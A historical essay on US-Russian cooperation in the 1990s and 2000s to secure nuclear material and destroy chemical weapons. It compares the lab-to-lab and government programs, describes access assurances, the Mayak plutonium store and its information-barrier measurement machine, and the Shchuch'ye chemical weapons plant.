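The government-to-government program had about $10 million for protecting nuclear material. Talmadge's *Striking a Balance*, a 2005 study based partly on interviews with participants, explains why the program moved slowly. The Defense Department held the money, the Energy Department managed the work, and the State Department had to approve travel and messages. Once the three had agreed on a position, American negotiators treated any departure from it as a concession to the Russians. A senior American official estimated that the two governments had one significant exchange every few months.

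Russian officials would at first discuss only civilian sites, and only material unfit for weapons. Stern (1996) gives their reasons in *U.S. Assistance Programs for Improving MPC&A in the Former Soviet Union*. (MPC&A stands for the protection, control and accounting of nuclear material.) Many sites had broken fences and poor controls, and a survey would have shown a foreign government exactly where they were weak. The Soviet security system had also existed largely to keep American spies out, and many of the people who ran it were still in their jobs.

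Russia offered demonstrations at two plants that made low-enriched uranium fuel. In September 1993, after nearly two years of talks, the governments settled on one of them, at Elektrostal. Low-enriched uranium needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, so a thief would have gained almost nothing by stealing it. The same plant held thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which the agreement did not cover. American negotiators hoped the first project would lead to one that covered this material, but the Russians refused through 1994.

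In January 1995 Russia agreed to open sites with weapons-usable material, but it then turned away the American teams that came to survey them, partly because of a fight inside Minatom over who was in charge. By June 1995 the United States had spent about $1.5 million of the $30 million set aside for the work. That month Mikhailov and Hazel O'Leary, the US energy secretary, signed an agreement on surveys at five sites, and the teams finished them within two months.

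American participants often blamed their own bureaucracy for the lost years. Pilat objected that the Russian bureaucracy was at least as responsible. But the Defense Department's rule that its money be spent in the United States did real damage. The program could not pay Russian workers or buy Russian equipment, so a Russian institute that opened its buildings would have received American hardware but no income.

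During the slow talks, from August 1992, Ron Augustson and Mark Mullen of Los Alamos worked on plans for the Mayak storage site with three specialists from Arzamas-16: Rady Ilkaev, Sergei Zykov and Vladimir Yuferev. At a seminar in St. Petersburg that October, Mullen sketched a computerized accounting system for Zykov on a paper napkin. Almost nothing came of the storage project at the time, but because of the talks, the five men knew one another and one another's methods well when the laboratories got their chance.

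### Six contracts in six weeks

In January 1994, Augustson, Mullen and their Russian colleagues proposed adding material protection to the new umbrella contract. Hecker could not agree without the Energy Department. He had written to O'Leary in 1993 that nuclear material in the former Soviet Union was her department's most important security problem, but had received little response.

In April Hecker met Charles Curtis, who had just become undersecretary. The day before, members of Congress had criticized Curtis at a hearing over reported thefts of nuclear material and the lack of progress in stopping them. Curtis immediately approved the plan Hecker had prepared and promised to find about $2 million for that year. Younger then called Ilkaev, who needed permission from Moscow and had it by the end of the weekend.

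Six weeks later Hecker signed six contracts for material protection at Arzamas-16. He signed similar ones at Chelyabinsk-70 and at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. As he and Belugin passed through the double fence around Arzamas-16, Hecker asked how Belugin knew that nobody was carrying plutonium out in a lunchbox. Belugin said that it could not happen, because the consequences for the thief would be grave. Hecker kept asking, and Belugin finally said, "It's a problem," more than two years after Hecker had first raised the subject.

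Construction of a model system at Arzamas-16 began within two months, and the system was running by January 1995. Central computers monitored the nuclear material and raised an alarm at any unauthorized change. The designers meant the system as a showpiece for other Minatom plants.

### Building 116

Building 116 of the Kurchatov Institute, just off the streets of Moscow, held 70 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as fuel for tests of a model space reactor. By GAO's measure of 25 kilograms per bomb, that was nearly enough for three.

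According to Talmadge, only a decrepit chain-link fence and an unarmed night watchman had separated this uranium from the city. Nothing prevented workers in the building from walking out with some of it. When Hecker visited a reactor at the institute in June 1994, he found a guard without a rifle and some windows without bars.

The two sides repaired the existing fence and built new ones. They installed video cameras to watch the sensitive areas and put radiation detectors at the exits, so that anyone leaving with uranium would set off an alarm. Much of the equipment was Russian. The main work took two months, according to Stern, and in December 1994 senior White House and Energy Department officials toured the improvements. The institute could move faster than Arzamas-16 because it did not belong to Minatom and did not need its permission.

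Minatom's experts visited the building in February 1995. Rose Gottemoeller, who had handled Russian affairs at the National Security Council, told Talmadge that the Americans had given up approaching Minatom, but that Minatom began approaching them after the Kurchatov demonstration.

Talmadge writes that Mikhailov had the Kurchatov demonstration moved to his office, but Lab-to-Lab's *Nuclear Materials*, part of a history project by American and Russian participants, says it was the model from Arzamas-16, which he saw that spring and ordered to Minatom's headquarters in May 1995. The second version is more likely, because Arzamas-16 had built its model for display, while much of the Kurchatov demonstration was fixed to Building 116. In both accounts, Mikhailov used the exhibit to persuade officials and plant managers from across the nuclear complex. Many of them would have been suspicious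 of the same pitch from an American.

Talmadge puts the cost of the laboratories' first successes at less than $2 million. The government-to-government program had spent nearly as much by the middle of 1995 but had achieved little beyond Elektrostal, so funding does not explain the difference in results. American funding for material protection then rose to more than $40 million in fiscal year 1995, almost $100 million in 1996 and almost $115 million in 1997. The lab-to-lab share had reached $45 million by 1996.

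### How the laboratories worked together

Under the lab-to-lab program, American laboratories contracted directly with Russian institutes, and each contract listed what the institute would deliver. The institute therefore earned money by letting the work go ahead. After the Energy Department took over the government-to-government program in fiscal year 1996, that program began using the same kind of contract and also sped up.

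At Chelyabinsk-70, American contracts paid for security work the institute already wanted to do. *U.S./Russian Cooperative Efforts to Enhance Nuclear Material Protection, Control, and Accounting* (Tsygankov, Churikov et al., 1998), a paper by Russian and American project staff, reports that the institute had begun modernizing its security in 1993 on Minatom's orders. Minatom approved the plan but sent no additional money, so the work went slowly.

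The two sides started with an area that contained three research reactors. Livermore and Sandia ran a two-week workshop at the institute on finding weaknesses in a building's defenses, and the participants practiced on one of the institute's buildings. Workers then fitted hardened doors, metal grilles on the lower windows, vibration sensors, and readers that identify people by the shape of their hands. The institute's MARS-90 system processed the alarms. After a Russian hand reader met all the requirements in a trial, the institute began ordering parts to build eight of them for use alongside four American ones. The batteries in the radiation monitors failed at first because of how the facility operated. The system went into service in May 1998.

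At Arzamas-16, too, half the equipment in the demonstration was Russian, and the joint plan was in both Russian and English. Russian equipment gave local firms and institutes some business and was easier to maintain. According to Augustson, the Russians also intended to use their own equipment in the most sensitive parts of their plants. That probably made approval easier, but it removed a reason for American engineers to enter those areas.

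The physics institute in Obninsk, which held the tens of thousands of pocket-sized fuel disks, now had doors that checked an employee's pass and weight. Its engineers could compare the laboratories' program with the government program because both had operated there. All those Stern interviewed preferred the laboratories' way of working. Any contractor would favor the customer with fewer rules, but these engineers gave a specific example. Halfway through one project, they had found a better device from another supplier and switched to it, which they said the government program would not have allowed.

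The FSB could have blocked the American scientists' access to the closed cities. Talmadge reports that Russian scientists brought FSB representatives into the informal talks early, while they could still influence the plan. This made the representatives less likely to veto it once it was finished.

Each group of scientists also took responsibility for persuading its own government. As Hecker put it, "you work your government, we'll work our government." By the time officials in Washington or Moscow saw a proposal, the people who would carry it out had already agreed on the details, so officials who rejected it would be overruling their own experts.

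Access depended on keeping plans quiet until they were ready. In 1995 the two governments decided to write a joint report to Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin on the security of nuclear material. The Defense and State Departments insisted that it include the laboratories' tentative plan for the four Russian plants that assembled and dismantled warheads. The Russian scientists had not yet had time to win support for the plan at home. Russian officials removed it from the report, and the presidents never received a final version.

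Some Energy Department officials later criticized the scientists' methods. They told Talmadge that the laboratories had picked projects almost at random, and sometimes started with those that would build the most trust rather than those that would protect material soonest. In Moscow, a senior Minatom official complained to Stern that the lab-to-lab program was chaotic. Starting with easy projects made sense for scientists trying to get into closed buildings, but officials responsible for the budget could reasonably ask what those projects had protected.

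Most of this history comes from people who took part in it. Lab-to-Lab's *Biographical Information for US and Russian Contributors* shows what they had at stake. Ilkaev became director of the Arzamas-16 institute in 1996. Yuri Churikov, a theoretical physicist at Chelyabinsk-70, was chosen to lead its new material protection division. Curtis became the first president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers. Stern had worked at Livermore. Talmadge notes that some important figures refused to be interviewed.

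The Russian participants' accounts largely match the Americans' but differ in emphasis. Churikov credits the program with strengthening Russia's own security and adds that such cooperation works when relations between the two states are normal. Gennady Pshakin of Obninsk wanted the two countries to use their experience to help others protect nuclear material. Neither describes Russia as a recipient of aid. When Ilkaev first met Augustson and Mullen in 1992, he told them that Arzamas-16 and Los Alamos had caused the problem and had to solve it.

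### The sites each program reached

A list of sites is better evidence than the participants' memories. Talmadge rated each site by the amount of nuclear material it held and by how secret its work was. Her lists give these totals for sites where work had begun by 1997:

| Talmadge's rating | Lab-to-lab program (9 sites) | Government-to-government program (17 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material: high | 5 | 1 |
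| Nuclear material: moderate | 4 | 7 |
| Nuclear material: low | 0 | 9 |
| Secrecy of the work: high | 3 | 1 |
| Secrecy of the work: moderate | 5 | 1 |
| Secrecy of the work: low | 1 | 15 |

The laboratories had reached both weapons design institutes, as well as the huge Siberian Chemical Combine at Tomsk-7 and a reprocessing plant at Krasnoyarsk-26. The government program had more sites, but many were universities and research institutes, and one of these held only a few grams of weapons-usable material. Mayak was the government program's only site with a high rating on either scale.

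The comparison is somewhat unfair to the government program. From the start, that program dealt mainly with civilian sites, while the lab-to-lab program dealt mainly with Minatom's defense sites. Russian negotiators had insisted on the civilian limit, so the division partly reflected the diplomats' failure, but it meant that the two programs were not competing for the same buildings. Ministers also helped the laboratories. Two of the nine sites, Krasnoyarsk-26 and the enrichment plant at Sverdlovsk-44, were on a list of facilities that Mikhailov opened in a one-page statement he signed with O'Leary.

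The most secret sites were not necessarily the most exposed to theft. Talmadge rates the Luch plant at Podolsk low for secrecy, yet the uranium theft of 1992 took place there. A plant worker stole a little at a time, staying within the losses that the plant's accountants allowed. All seven of the government program's sites rated moderate for material held more than a metric ton of highly enriched uranium, so protecting them mattered even if getting into them was less of an achievement.

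Even after work began at a site, Americans could not enter every building there. Russian law barred them from the most sensitive buildings at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, where the laboratories negotiated assurances, such as photographs and written certificates, in place of entry. The laboratories proposed the same for the warhead assembly plants, and the two ministries agreed to it in writing in the winter of 1997–98.

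### Visits in return

Russian weapons scientists also visited American laboratories. Belugin and Nechai had gone to the United States before Hecker and Nuckolls went to Russia, and Russian specialists later attended workshops on material protection at Los Alamos. These visits let the Russian institutes deal with the Americans as equals, which Pavlovskii and his colleagues had asked for from the beginning. The visits did not give Russia any inspection rights.

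In the government-to-government program, reciprocity limited American access. The two governments had first arranged visits to plutonium stores at Mayak and at Hanford, the American plutonium production site in Washington State. According to Talmadge, when work began at Mayak in 1996, Russian officials would not let Americans into any part of the site if Russians had been kept out of the comparable part of Hanford.

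Equal treatment meant that if the Energy Department closed one type of storage building at Hanford to Russian visitors, its own engineers could not enter that type of building at Mayak, however poor the locks were. Equal treatment can open sites when both governments want to inspect, as they did under START. But the Americans wanted to enter Mayak to fix its security, and Russia had no similar work to do at Hanford.

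The United States could have shown the Russians more of Hanford, or the two sides could have agreed on a substitute for entry, as the laboratories did at Arzamas-16. Talmadge found that the government program never produced such a substitute. The Russian position was not unreasonable, since Mayak made parts for warheads and a security officer there would have struggled to justify giving Americans a better view of it than Russians had been given of Hanford. Mikhailov had asked for nothing in return in 1990, but he was showing his guests an accelerator and a laser rather than a plant that made warhead parts.

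## Checking work and material without entering or seeing

Americans could not enter the most sensitive buildings at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, but the laboratories negotiated other assurances that let work begin there. For a plutonium store that the United States was funding at Mayak, American weapons laboratories designed a machine to measure a secret object and show only whether it passed an agreed test. A photograph can show a new door but not the contents of a sealed container, which the machine could test. The machine could not, however, show whether the guards locked the door.

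### Photographs, certificates and reports

American and Russian scientists developed the assurances together, with the Energy Department's permission. According to Talmadge, they were to include written certificates from Russian officials about the work done, technical reports on it by Russian institutes, and photographs and videotape of the equipment in use after installation. The two sides could add other measures for a particular site. An American project manager would receive evidence about a building that no American had entered, without the Russian institute breaking the law.

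In the fall of 1995 the laboratories agreed in general that such evidence was acceptable. Applying that agreement to particular buildings at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 then took the project leaders enormous effort, because each had to trust the other personally. Once they had settled the measures, work began in the most sensitive buildings at both sites.

The four warhead assembly plants were even more secret. Avangard was in the same closed city as the Arzamas-16 institute, and the other three were at Lesnoy, Trekhgorny and Zarechny. Talmadge writes that each plant held thousands or tens of thousands of kilograms of both plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The written agreement of winter 1997–98 extended assurances to these plants, and the Energy Department's budget request for fiscal year 1998 included more money for them.

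RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported that the warhead plant at Sarov, formerly Arzamas-16, received monitoring devices and other equipment in 1998. Installation then stalled because American experts could not get in, although the written commitment was supposed to make their entry unnecessary.

In October 1999 the two governments signed another agreement that accepted assurances wherever Russian law prohibited American entry. The Energy Department had already stopped signing new contracts at the two weapons institutes and the assembly plants, and according to Talmadge it kept to that policy despite the agreement.

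The Energy Department's guidance of January 2000 let project teams use assurances again. Entry remained the preferred method. If a site refused entry, the team could propose a combination of photographs and videotapes taken before and after installation, a visual inspection by one team member, and written certificates from the site director. Both the site and the department had to accept the combination, which then became part of the contract. The department would pay only after receiving the evidence, just as the Defense Department paid only after delivery in its service contracts. By February 2001 the Energy Department was trying this approach at Sarov and Snezhinsk (formerly Chelyabinsk-70), but had not reached an agreement at either site.

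### Four reasons to enter a building

Energy Department officials told GAO that their teams needed physical access for four purposes:

- to confirm what type of material they were protecting
- to design a security system that suited it
- to make sure that the equipment was properly installed
- to make sure that the site operated the system properly and used the equipment as intended

Some substitutes served these purposes better than others. Besides the assurances the laboratories had negotiated, a 1999 internal Energy Department report that Talmadge quotes listed drawings and other documents, conversations with site staff, comparison with similar American plants, and operating data from the installed equipment.

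| Substitute | Identify the material | Design the system | Confirm installation | Confirm proper use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and videotape, before and after | No | Partly: they show doors and windows | Yes, for visible equipment | Only at the time of filming |
| Drawings, documents and talks with site staff | On Russia's word | Yes, if accurate and complete | On Russia's word | On Russia's word |
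| Comparison with similar American plants | A likely answer | Partly | No | No |
| Certificates from officials and reports by Russian institutes | On Russia's word | No | On Russia's word | On Russia's word |
| Inspection by one American | Only with a measuring instrument | Yes | Yes | On the day of the visit |
| Operating data from the equipment | No | No | Partly: they show that it runs | Yes, if nobody alters the records |

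The substitutes were weakest at identifying the material. At Tomsk-7, an American team did not verify what it was protecting and installed systems around material that reviewers thought posed little proliferation risk. Limited access also hampered design. The Energy Department's guidelines called for barriers close to the material, where a thief could not easily bypass them, but some sites let the Americans see only the perimeter, so they could not plan those barriers.

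Photographs are most useful as proof of installation when the equipment is simple. At Mayak, the Energy Department covered trenches holding more than 5,000 containers of plutonium with interlocking concrete blocks that weighed a ton each. A photograph of the blocks is good evidence of protection because they work without electricity or an attentive guard. A photograph of a radiation monitor is weaker evidence because it does not show whether the monitor is switched on.

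When GAO's auditors toured nine Russian sites, they saw how much proper use could depend on the staff. At one site, the gate to the central store stood open and unattended during the day. At another, the auditors set off the metal detectors and the guards did not react, and the radiation monitors were not working. A third site had received heavy containers that could be bolted to the floor, but some were empty while nuclear material remained in older, weaker ones. A site director would probably not have disclosed any of these problems in a written certification.

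But visitors see only how a site is run that day. At some sites the department paid the Russians to collect data on how often the radiation monitors ran and why they failed or were turned off. These records cover the months between visits, although the Americans still have to trust the people who keep them.

### What the reviewers found

At Sarov, the American team gave Russian staff security components to install in some of the buildings it could not enter. The Technical Survey Team, eight specialists from American laboratories who reviewed projects for the Energy Department, found that security there had improved incrementally but that the risk of theft remained high.

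This is evidence against handing over equipment without checks. It is weaker evidence against stricter assurances, with agreed photographs and payment only after delivery, because the department had not yet tried them. Talmadge counts the start of work at Arzamas-16 as a success, whereas the reviewers asked how hard it would now be to steal something. Both judgments can be correct, since starting work in a secret building does not make it secure.

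The reviewers assessed 30 sites and found that the systems were reducing the risk of theft at 22. It was too soon to tell at two, and there was little or no reduction at the other six. Lack of access explained the result at Sarov and at Elektrostal, where the Americans still could not enter the buildings with highly enriched uranium. Tomsk-7, the site with the unidentified material, was also among the six. The other three were failures of design or equipment. At the Bochvar Institute and the Petersburg Nuclear Physics Institute, the teams had installed equipment around the perimeter instead of near the material, and at Lytkarino the strengthened doors were ineffective. Chelyabinsk-70, where the laboratories had also negotiated assurances, was not among the six.

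The reviewers did not generally visit Russia and relied on documents and meetings with the American project teams. Yet they dismissed assurances, arguing that they could not properly review work at sites the Americans could not enter. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because a reviewer can question an American colleague who has been inside the vault, but has no such witness when the evidence is a certificate from the site director.

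Work on Russian weapons buildings that Americans could not enter seems to have been easier to start than to finish. GAO reported that 127 buildings in the weapons complex needed security systems, and the Americans could enter 34 of them. Work had started in 78, so at least 44 of those were buildings they could not enter. But only 32 of the 78 had a completed system or "rapid upgrades", basic measures such as bricked-up windows and stronger doors. The 1999 halt to new contracts also held work back, and the 32 buildings may not all be among the 34 that the Americans could enter.

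Assurances are easier to accept when the alternative is no work. In February 2001 the department was not installing systems in 104 buildings across Russia that held hundreds of tons of weapons-usable material, because it lacked access. A new door is probably better than the old one, even if Americans have seen it only in a photograph. But the department could have paid for equipment that protected the wrong material, as at Tomsk-7, and then counted the building as secure. Accepting photographs at one site might also have encouraged other sites to stop admitting Americans.

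### The plutonium store at Mayak

The Defense Department was paying to build the Mayak Fissile Material Storage Facility for uranium and plutonium from dismantled Russian warheads. It wanted to know what Russia would put in the facility, which photographs could not show. Russia said it lacked storage space, but according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996), American agencies had been unable to confirm the shortage.

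In October 1992 the United States agreed to spend $15 million on the design of a Russian storage facility for fissile material. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Mayak Fissile Material Storage Facility* (1998) describes what followed. The facility was originally planned for Tomsk-7, but Minatom could not get construction permits there, so the project moved to Mayak. In 1994 Russia decided to store the containers upright instead of on their sides, which required extensive design changes. Work on the foundation began that fall. The building was to hold 50,000 containers of material from about 12,500 warheads.

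In 1994, the US Army Corps of Engineers estimated the total cost at more than $800 million. The Defense Department told Congress in 1996 that it would pay no more than half, and it planned to spend at least $185 million. By January 2003, Russia's share was still unpaid and the United States expected to spend $385 million on a smaller version, according to GAO (2003).

American officials wanted reasonable assurance that the store would contain only material from dismantled weapons and that Russia would not use it in weapons again. Without a check, Russia could have filled the store with plutonium from power reactors and kept its weapons plutonium elsewhere. Russia could also have kept warhead parts there as a reserve, at American expense, although the 1991 law called for a commitment to keep such parts out of new weapons.

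In October 1994 Russian officials said they were prepared to make both pledges, but letting Americans confirm them could expose secrets. The shape, mass and composition of a warhead's plutonium parts can help a foreign expert work out how the warhead functions. Digges (2004), writing for Bellona, reported that even the total amount Russia planned to store had been a closely guarded secret because it revealed the country's strategic nuclear capability.

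Russia also appeared to link its pledges to similar American ones. The United States replied that it had a right to check the store because it was paying for it, and that this gave Russia no right to enter American stores. Wider negotiations on inspecting both countries' plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons, exchanging data on stockpiles, and monitoring warheads awaiting dismantlement could have removed the disagreement. But they stopped in late 1995, and early the next year the Defense Department and Minatom agreed to deal with Mayak separately.

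Technical experts met in June 1996 and concluded that the store's own accounting system, with some added inspection equipment, could produce the data the Americans needed. But the governments had not discussed how much of the data Americans would see. The Defense Department had no position on how much access it required, and American agencies disagreed about which forum should handle the talks.

GAO warned in 1996 that the United States might have to choose between ending aid for a half-built storage facility and giving up some of its access. A senior Defense Department official answered that the details could be settled later, and that even a partly built facility would help if Russia finished it alone. That may have been true, but a government that expects to receive the building either way has little reason to accept inspections.

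GAO suggested that Congress consider tying the department's authority to fund the store to progress on an access agreement. A House provision had instead proposed a $275 million limit on American spending, and the program's director adopted that figure as the most she expected to spend. A spending limit reduces what the United States can lose but gives Russia no reason to open the store.

### A measurement behind an information barrier

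American weapons laboratories worked on a way for Russia to prove its pledge about the material without showing the material. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* (MacArthur 2002) defined the task as proving that secret material is consistent with a declaration without revealing any of its secret characteristics. An information barrier uses shielding, electronics and procedures to keep the measurement inside the machine and let out only a simple result.

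MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues (2001), in *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*, specified a machine for Room 358 of the Mayak store. It was to check four attributes of a container's contents:

- Plutonium is present.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is no higher than 0.1.
- The plutonium is in metallic form.
- Its mass is above an agreed threshold.

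The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 depends on how long uranium fuel stays in a reactor. The fuel produces plutonium-239, the isotope that bomb designers want, and some of that turns into plutonium-240 if the fuel stays in. A low ratio means the operators took the fuel out early, as they do when they want plutonium for weapons. Operators of power reactors usually leave it in much longer.

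A measurement would go roughly as follows, with invented figures for the contents:

1. The staff select a container at random, read its bar code and place it in the machine. The bar-code reader has no connection to the sealed electronics.
2. One detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, so the pattern of arrivals indicates how much of this isotope is present. Suppose the answer is 240 grams.
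3. Another detector measures the energies of gamma rays, which differ from isotope to isotope. It finds 0.06 grams of plutonium-240 for every gram of plutonium-239.
4. Computers in a sealed and shielded cabinet divide 240 by 0.06 and get 4,000 grams of plutonium-239. Adding the 240 grams gives 4.24 kilograms of plutonium, ignoring small amounts of other isotopes.
5. The computers compare these results with the agreed thresholds. The ratio of 0.06 is below 0.1, and 4.24 kilograms is above a mass threshold of, say, 500 grams.
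6. Green lights come on for the attributes that pass, and the machine erases the measurement.

The people in the room see the lights but not the ratio of 0.06 or the mass of 4.24 kilograms. If the container held plutonium from a power reactor, with the same 240 grams of plutonium-240 but a ratio of 0.4, the computers would calculate 600 grams of plutonium-239 and 840 grams in all. The contents would pass the mass test but fail the ratio test, and a red light would show the failure.

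No detector is exact, so the specification required the expected material to pass by at least three standard deviations, a measure of the likely error. If the standard deviation of the ratio were 0.01, a reading of 0.06 would be four standard deviations below the limit. A normal measurement could take no longer than an hour.

The specification defined the mass threshold as a percentage of the declared mass but left the percentage open. With a threshold of 500 grams, Russia could declare 4 kilograms, put in only 600 grams of weapons plutonium and still get green lights. The missing 3.4 kilograms would be more than 40 percent of the amount GAO considered enough for a bomb. A threshold of 80 percent, or 3.2 kilograms, would catch this, but the Americans would then have to know the declared mass, which Russia might want to keep secret.

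The machine would also test only a sample of the containers. If one in a hundred were false, and the machine never erred, 100 random measurements would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one false container. Three hundred would have about a 95 percent chance and would take up to 300 hours, less than two months at ordinary working hours. Russia would have much better odds of hiding just a few false containers among 50,000.

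A full set of green lights would still not prove that the plutonium came from a warhead, because Russia also had weapon-grade plutonium outside warheads, and metal made from it could have the same isotope ratio. A single measurement also could not prove that Russia would leave the material in the store. The Americans would have needed seals, cameras or repeated visits to check that.

### How each side could distrust the machine

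According to Close (2001), the country that owns the object must be sure that no secrets can get out, and the inspectors must be sure that the light accurately represents a measurement they cannot see.

A Russian security officer could suspect that the machine leaked data through its cables, its power supply or stray radio signals. MacArthur and colleagues therefore called for shielding around the electronics and filters on every signal that crossed the barrier. A separate circuit, the "security watchdog", would monitor the doors and switches. The machine would erase its secret data if someone tampered with it or the power failed, and no single faulty part could release a secret.

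An American inspector had the opposite worry, that someone had rigged the machine to show green whatever was inside. This worry was more serious because a Russian contractor was to build the machine in Russia. The specification called for two identical machines. The buyer would pick one at random for Mayak and send the other to Los Alamos for testing, so the contractor could not know which machine the Americans would examine. The contractor would also have to hand over the custom software's source code, the circuit diagrams, and X-rays and high-resolution photographs of the hardware.

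These demands partly conflict, because the steps that protect Russia's secrets also hide the machine's workings from the Americans. MacArthur (2000), in *Information Barriers*, notes that inspectors find it hard to trust a cabinet that is always closed. The designers therefore gave the machine an open mode for non-secret plutonium samples. With the doors open and extra screens attached, inspectors could watch each step of the calculation and compare it with what they knew about the sample. With a secret object inside, the doors would stay shut and the extra screens disconnected.

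Testing with known samples does not remove all suspicion, because a dishonest builder could design the machine to work correctly in open mode and give false results when the doors were closed. Measuring a known sample again with the doors closed would expose a machine that always gave false results in that mode, but not necessarily one that did so only after receiving a hidden signal. The Americans therefore also wanted the software, the diagrams and the second machine.

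### The demonstrations and the Trilateral Initiative

*The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* describes an event at Los Alamos on August 16, 2000, where Russian officials watched American scientists measure a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon, behind an information barrier. The scientists first measured two unclassified samples with the measuring machine open: a set of plutonium metal plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. They then closed the machine and measured the pit. The Russians chose one of the earlier samples, the oxide, to be measured again with the machine closed. The Americans also showed that the machine shut down if someone tried to breach the barrier.

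The mass threshold that day was 500 grams. This revealed no secrets, because the American government had already disclosed that every American pit with plutonium in it contains at least that much.

The demonstration included tests for age and symmetry, which the Mayak specification left out. The age test checked whether plutonium dated from before or after January 1, 1997, which could have helped distinguish old weapons material from recent production. The symmetry test checked for an even shape, as one might expect of a weapon part. Without these tests, the Mayak machine would have been less able to recognize material from a warhead.

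At Los Alamos, the Americans had a secret to protect and the Russians acted as the inspectors. The event therefore showed that the American government trusted the barrier with one of its own weapon parts, but not whether the FSB would trust it with a Russian one. However, according to *Gamma Ray Measurement Information Barriers for the FMTT Demonstration System*, Russian delegates to the Mayak talks and to a parallel international project had helped develop the design.

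American laboratories held other trials around the same time. Officials from Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, saw a similar machine in June 1999. Another demonstration followed in November 2000 at a workshop on an agreement to end Russian and American production of weapons plutonium. Sandia tested a related device in 1999 at Pantex, the American warhead assembly plant. It had built the device to identify weapons and their parts under a possible START III treaty, according to Seager (2007), *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*.

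Russia, the United States and the IAEA pursued a parallel project, the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes its aim as letting the two countries place secret forms of weapons plutonium and uranium under permanent IAEA monitoring. Ordinary IAEA inspections did not suit such material. They were designed for peaceful nuclear programs and would have revealed weapons secrets to inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave both governments reason to avoid. The project settled on three attributes to check: the presence of plutonium, its isotopic composition and its mass. It also produced a draft legal agreement.

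No weapons material came under monitoring as a result. Shea recalls that after elections in both countries, the new administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away". *Verification Is Possible*, a later paper on the project, also attributes its end to political change rather than a flaw in the work. According to the paper, scientists carried on and completed a prototype, which they demonstrated in 2009 to the satisfaction of both countries' security services. The demonstration supports the claim that the method could work, but the prototype was still unfinished when the project ended in 2002.

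### The store opens

The Mayak store opened years late. American officials had expected the first containers in 1999. In 2002 Bellona reported complaints that the local subcontractor was working without contracts of its own, and that the Pentagon had not yet approved a system for monitoring radiation around the building.

The store began accepting weapons material on July 11, 2006. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), a website that tracks the country's arsenal, said it was unclear whether the two governments had agreed on transparency, access and liability. It suggested that the United States might have given up on the matter and decided secure storage was more important. NTI's *Mayak Production Association* states that the governments had resolved all three disagreements before the store opened.

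The disputes had at least stopped blocking the store, perhaps because Russia had accepted inspections or perhaps because Washington had stopped insisting on them. When the store opened, the website found no report of real progress, so NTI's short statement is not enough to show that Americans gained the right to measure the plutonium. It is also unclear whether the machine designed for Room 358 ever tested a container there.

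The store now holds 25 tons of plutonium, according to *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024). Russia promised not to use this plutonium or another 15 tons in weapons, and assigned at least 34 of the 40 tons for disposal under an agreement with the United States. Russia formally withdrew from the agreement in 2025, The Moscow Times reported in *How Russia Tried to Con the U.S. Out of Money* (2025).

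## Chemical sites that opened and biological sites that did not

In July 2002 GAO's auditors visited Kizner and Shchuch'ye, two Russian depots that each held nearly 2 million artillery shells of nerve agent. Russian officials showed them the new fences around storage buildings, the gates, and parts of the perimeter. On the same trip, Christoff reports, Minatom kept the auditors out of a nuclear fuel plant in Novosibirsk and all of Mayak except the unfinished plutonium store. Four former biological weapons institutes admitted the auditors, but the Defense Ministry's own biological laboratories remained closed to American programs.

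### Seven declared depots

Russia had already disclosed where its chemical weapons were. It signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1993 and ratified it in 1997. The treaty gave members until 2007 to destroy any they had, with a possible extension to 2012. In 1998 Russia declared 40,000 metric tons at seven depots. About four-fifths was nerve agent, a single drop of which can kill. The rest was blister agent, which burns the skin and can kill if inhaled. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), inspected the stockpile regularly and reported to member governments, including the American one.

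| Depot | Contents | American aid |
|---|---|---|
| Shchuch'ye | Nerve agent, mostly in artillery shells | Destruction plant; security |
| Kizner | Nerve agent in artillery shells | Security; later, technical support for a destruction plant |
| Pochep, Maradykovsky, Leonidovka | Nerve agent in large aircraft bombs and spray tanks | No security aid by 2003 |
| Gorny, Kambarka | Blister agent in bulk containers | No security aid by 2003; Germany paid most of the cost of the plant at Gorny |

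The Defense Department worried most about Shchuch'ye and Kizner, because one person could carry some of the shells away.

### Designing the plant

The United States agreed in 1992 to help Russia destroy its chemical weapons, and in 1994 the Defense Department began planning a pilot plant near the Shchuch'ye depot. The plant would destroy most of the depot's 5,600 tons at about 500 tons a year, and Russia could copy the design at the other four nerve agent depots.

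In the Russian process, machines would drill into each shell, drain it and decontaminate the casing. A chemical compound would then neutralize the agent, and the plant would turn the product into a solid waste for storage in bunkers next door. During testing, American engineers found that the waste from the nerve agent VX could catch fire at too low a temperature. Russian engineers spent several months changing the compound.

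The Americans also needed to know exactly how the shells were made to tell whether their machines would extract the agent safely. Russia had declared these weapons and promised to destroy them, but it ignored or put off repeated requests for the specifications and did not supply enough of them until the end of January 1999. A GAO report that April listed this among the reasons the preliminary design was ten months late, along with the VX tests and Russian delays over permits.

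The cost was uncertain from the start. A 1995 estimate of $900 million was based on little design data, and GAO noted in 1996 that officials did not plan to cap American spending as they had at Mayak. The estimate fell to $750 million in 1999, rose to $890 million in 2001, and passed $1 billion by 2003. Russia was to provide the supporting infrastructure, including gas and water lines, sewers, housing and a railway from the depot. By 2001 the plan assumed Russia would spend $750 million on this infrastructure and on running the plant. According to Christoff, it had provided $25 million.

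### Congress blocks the money

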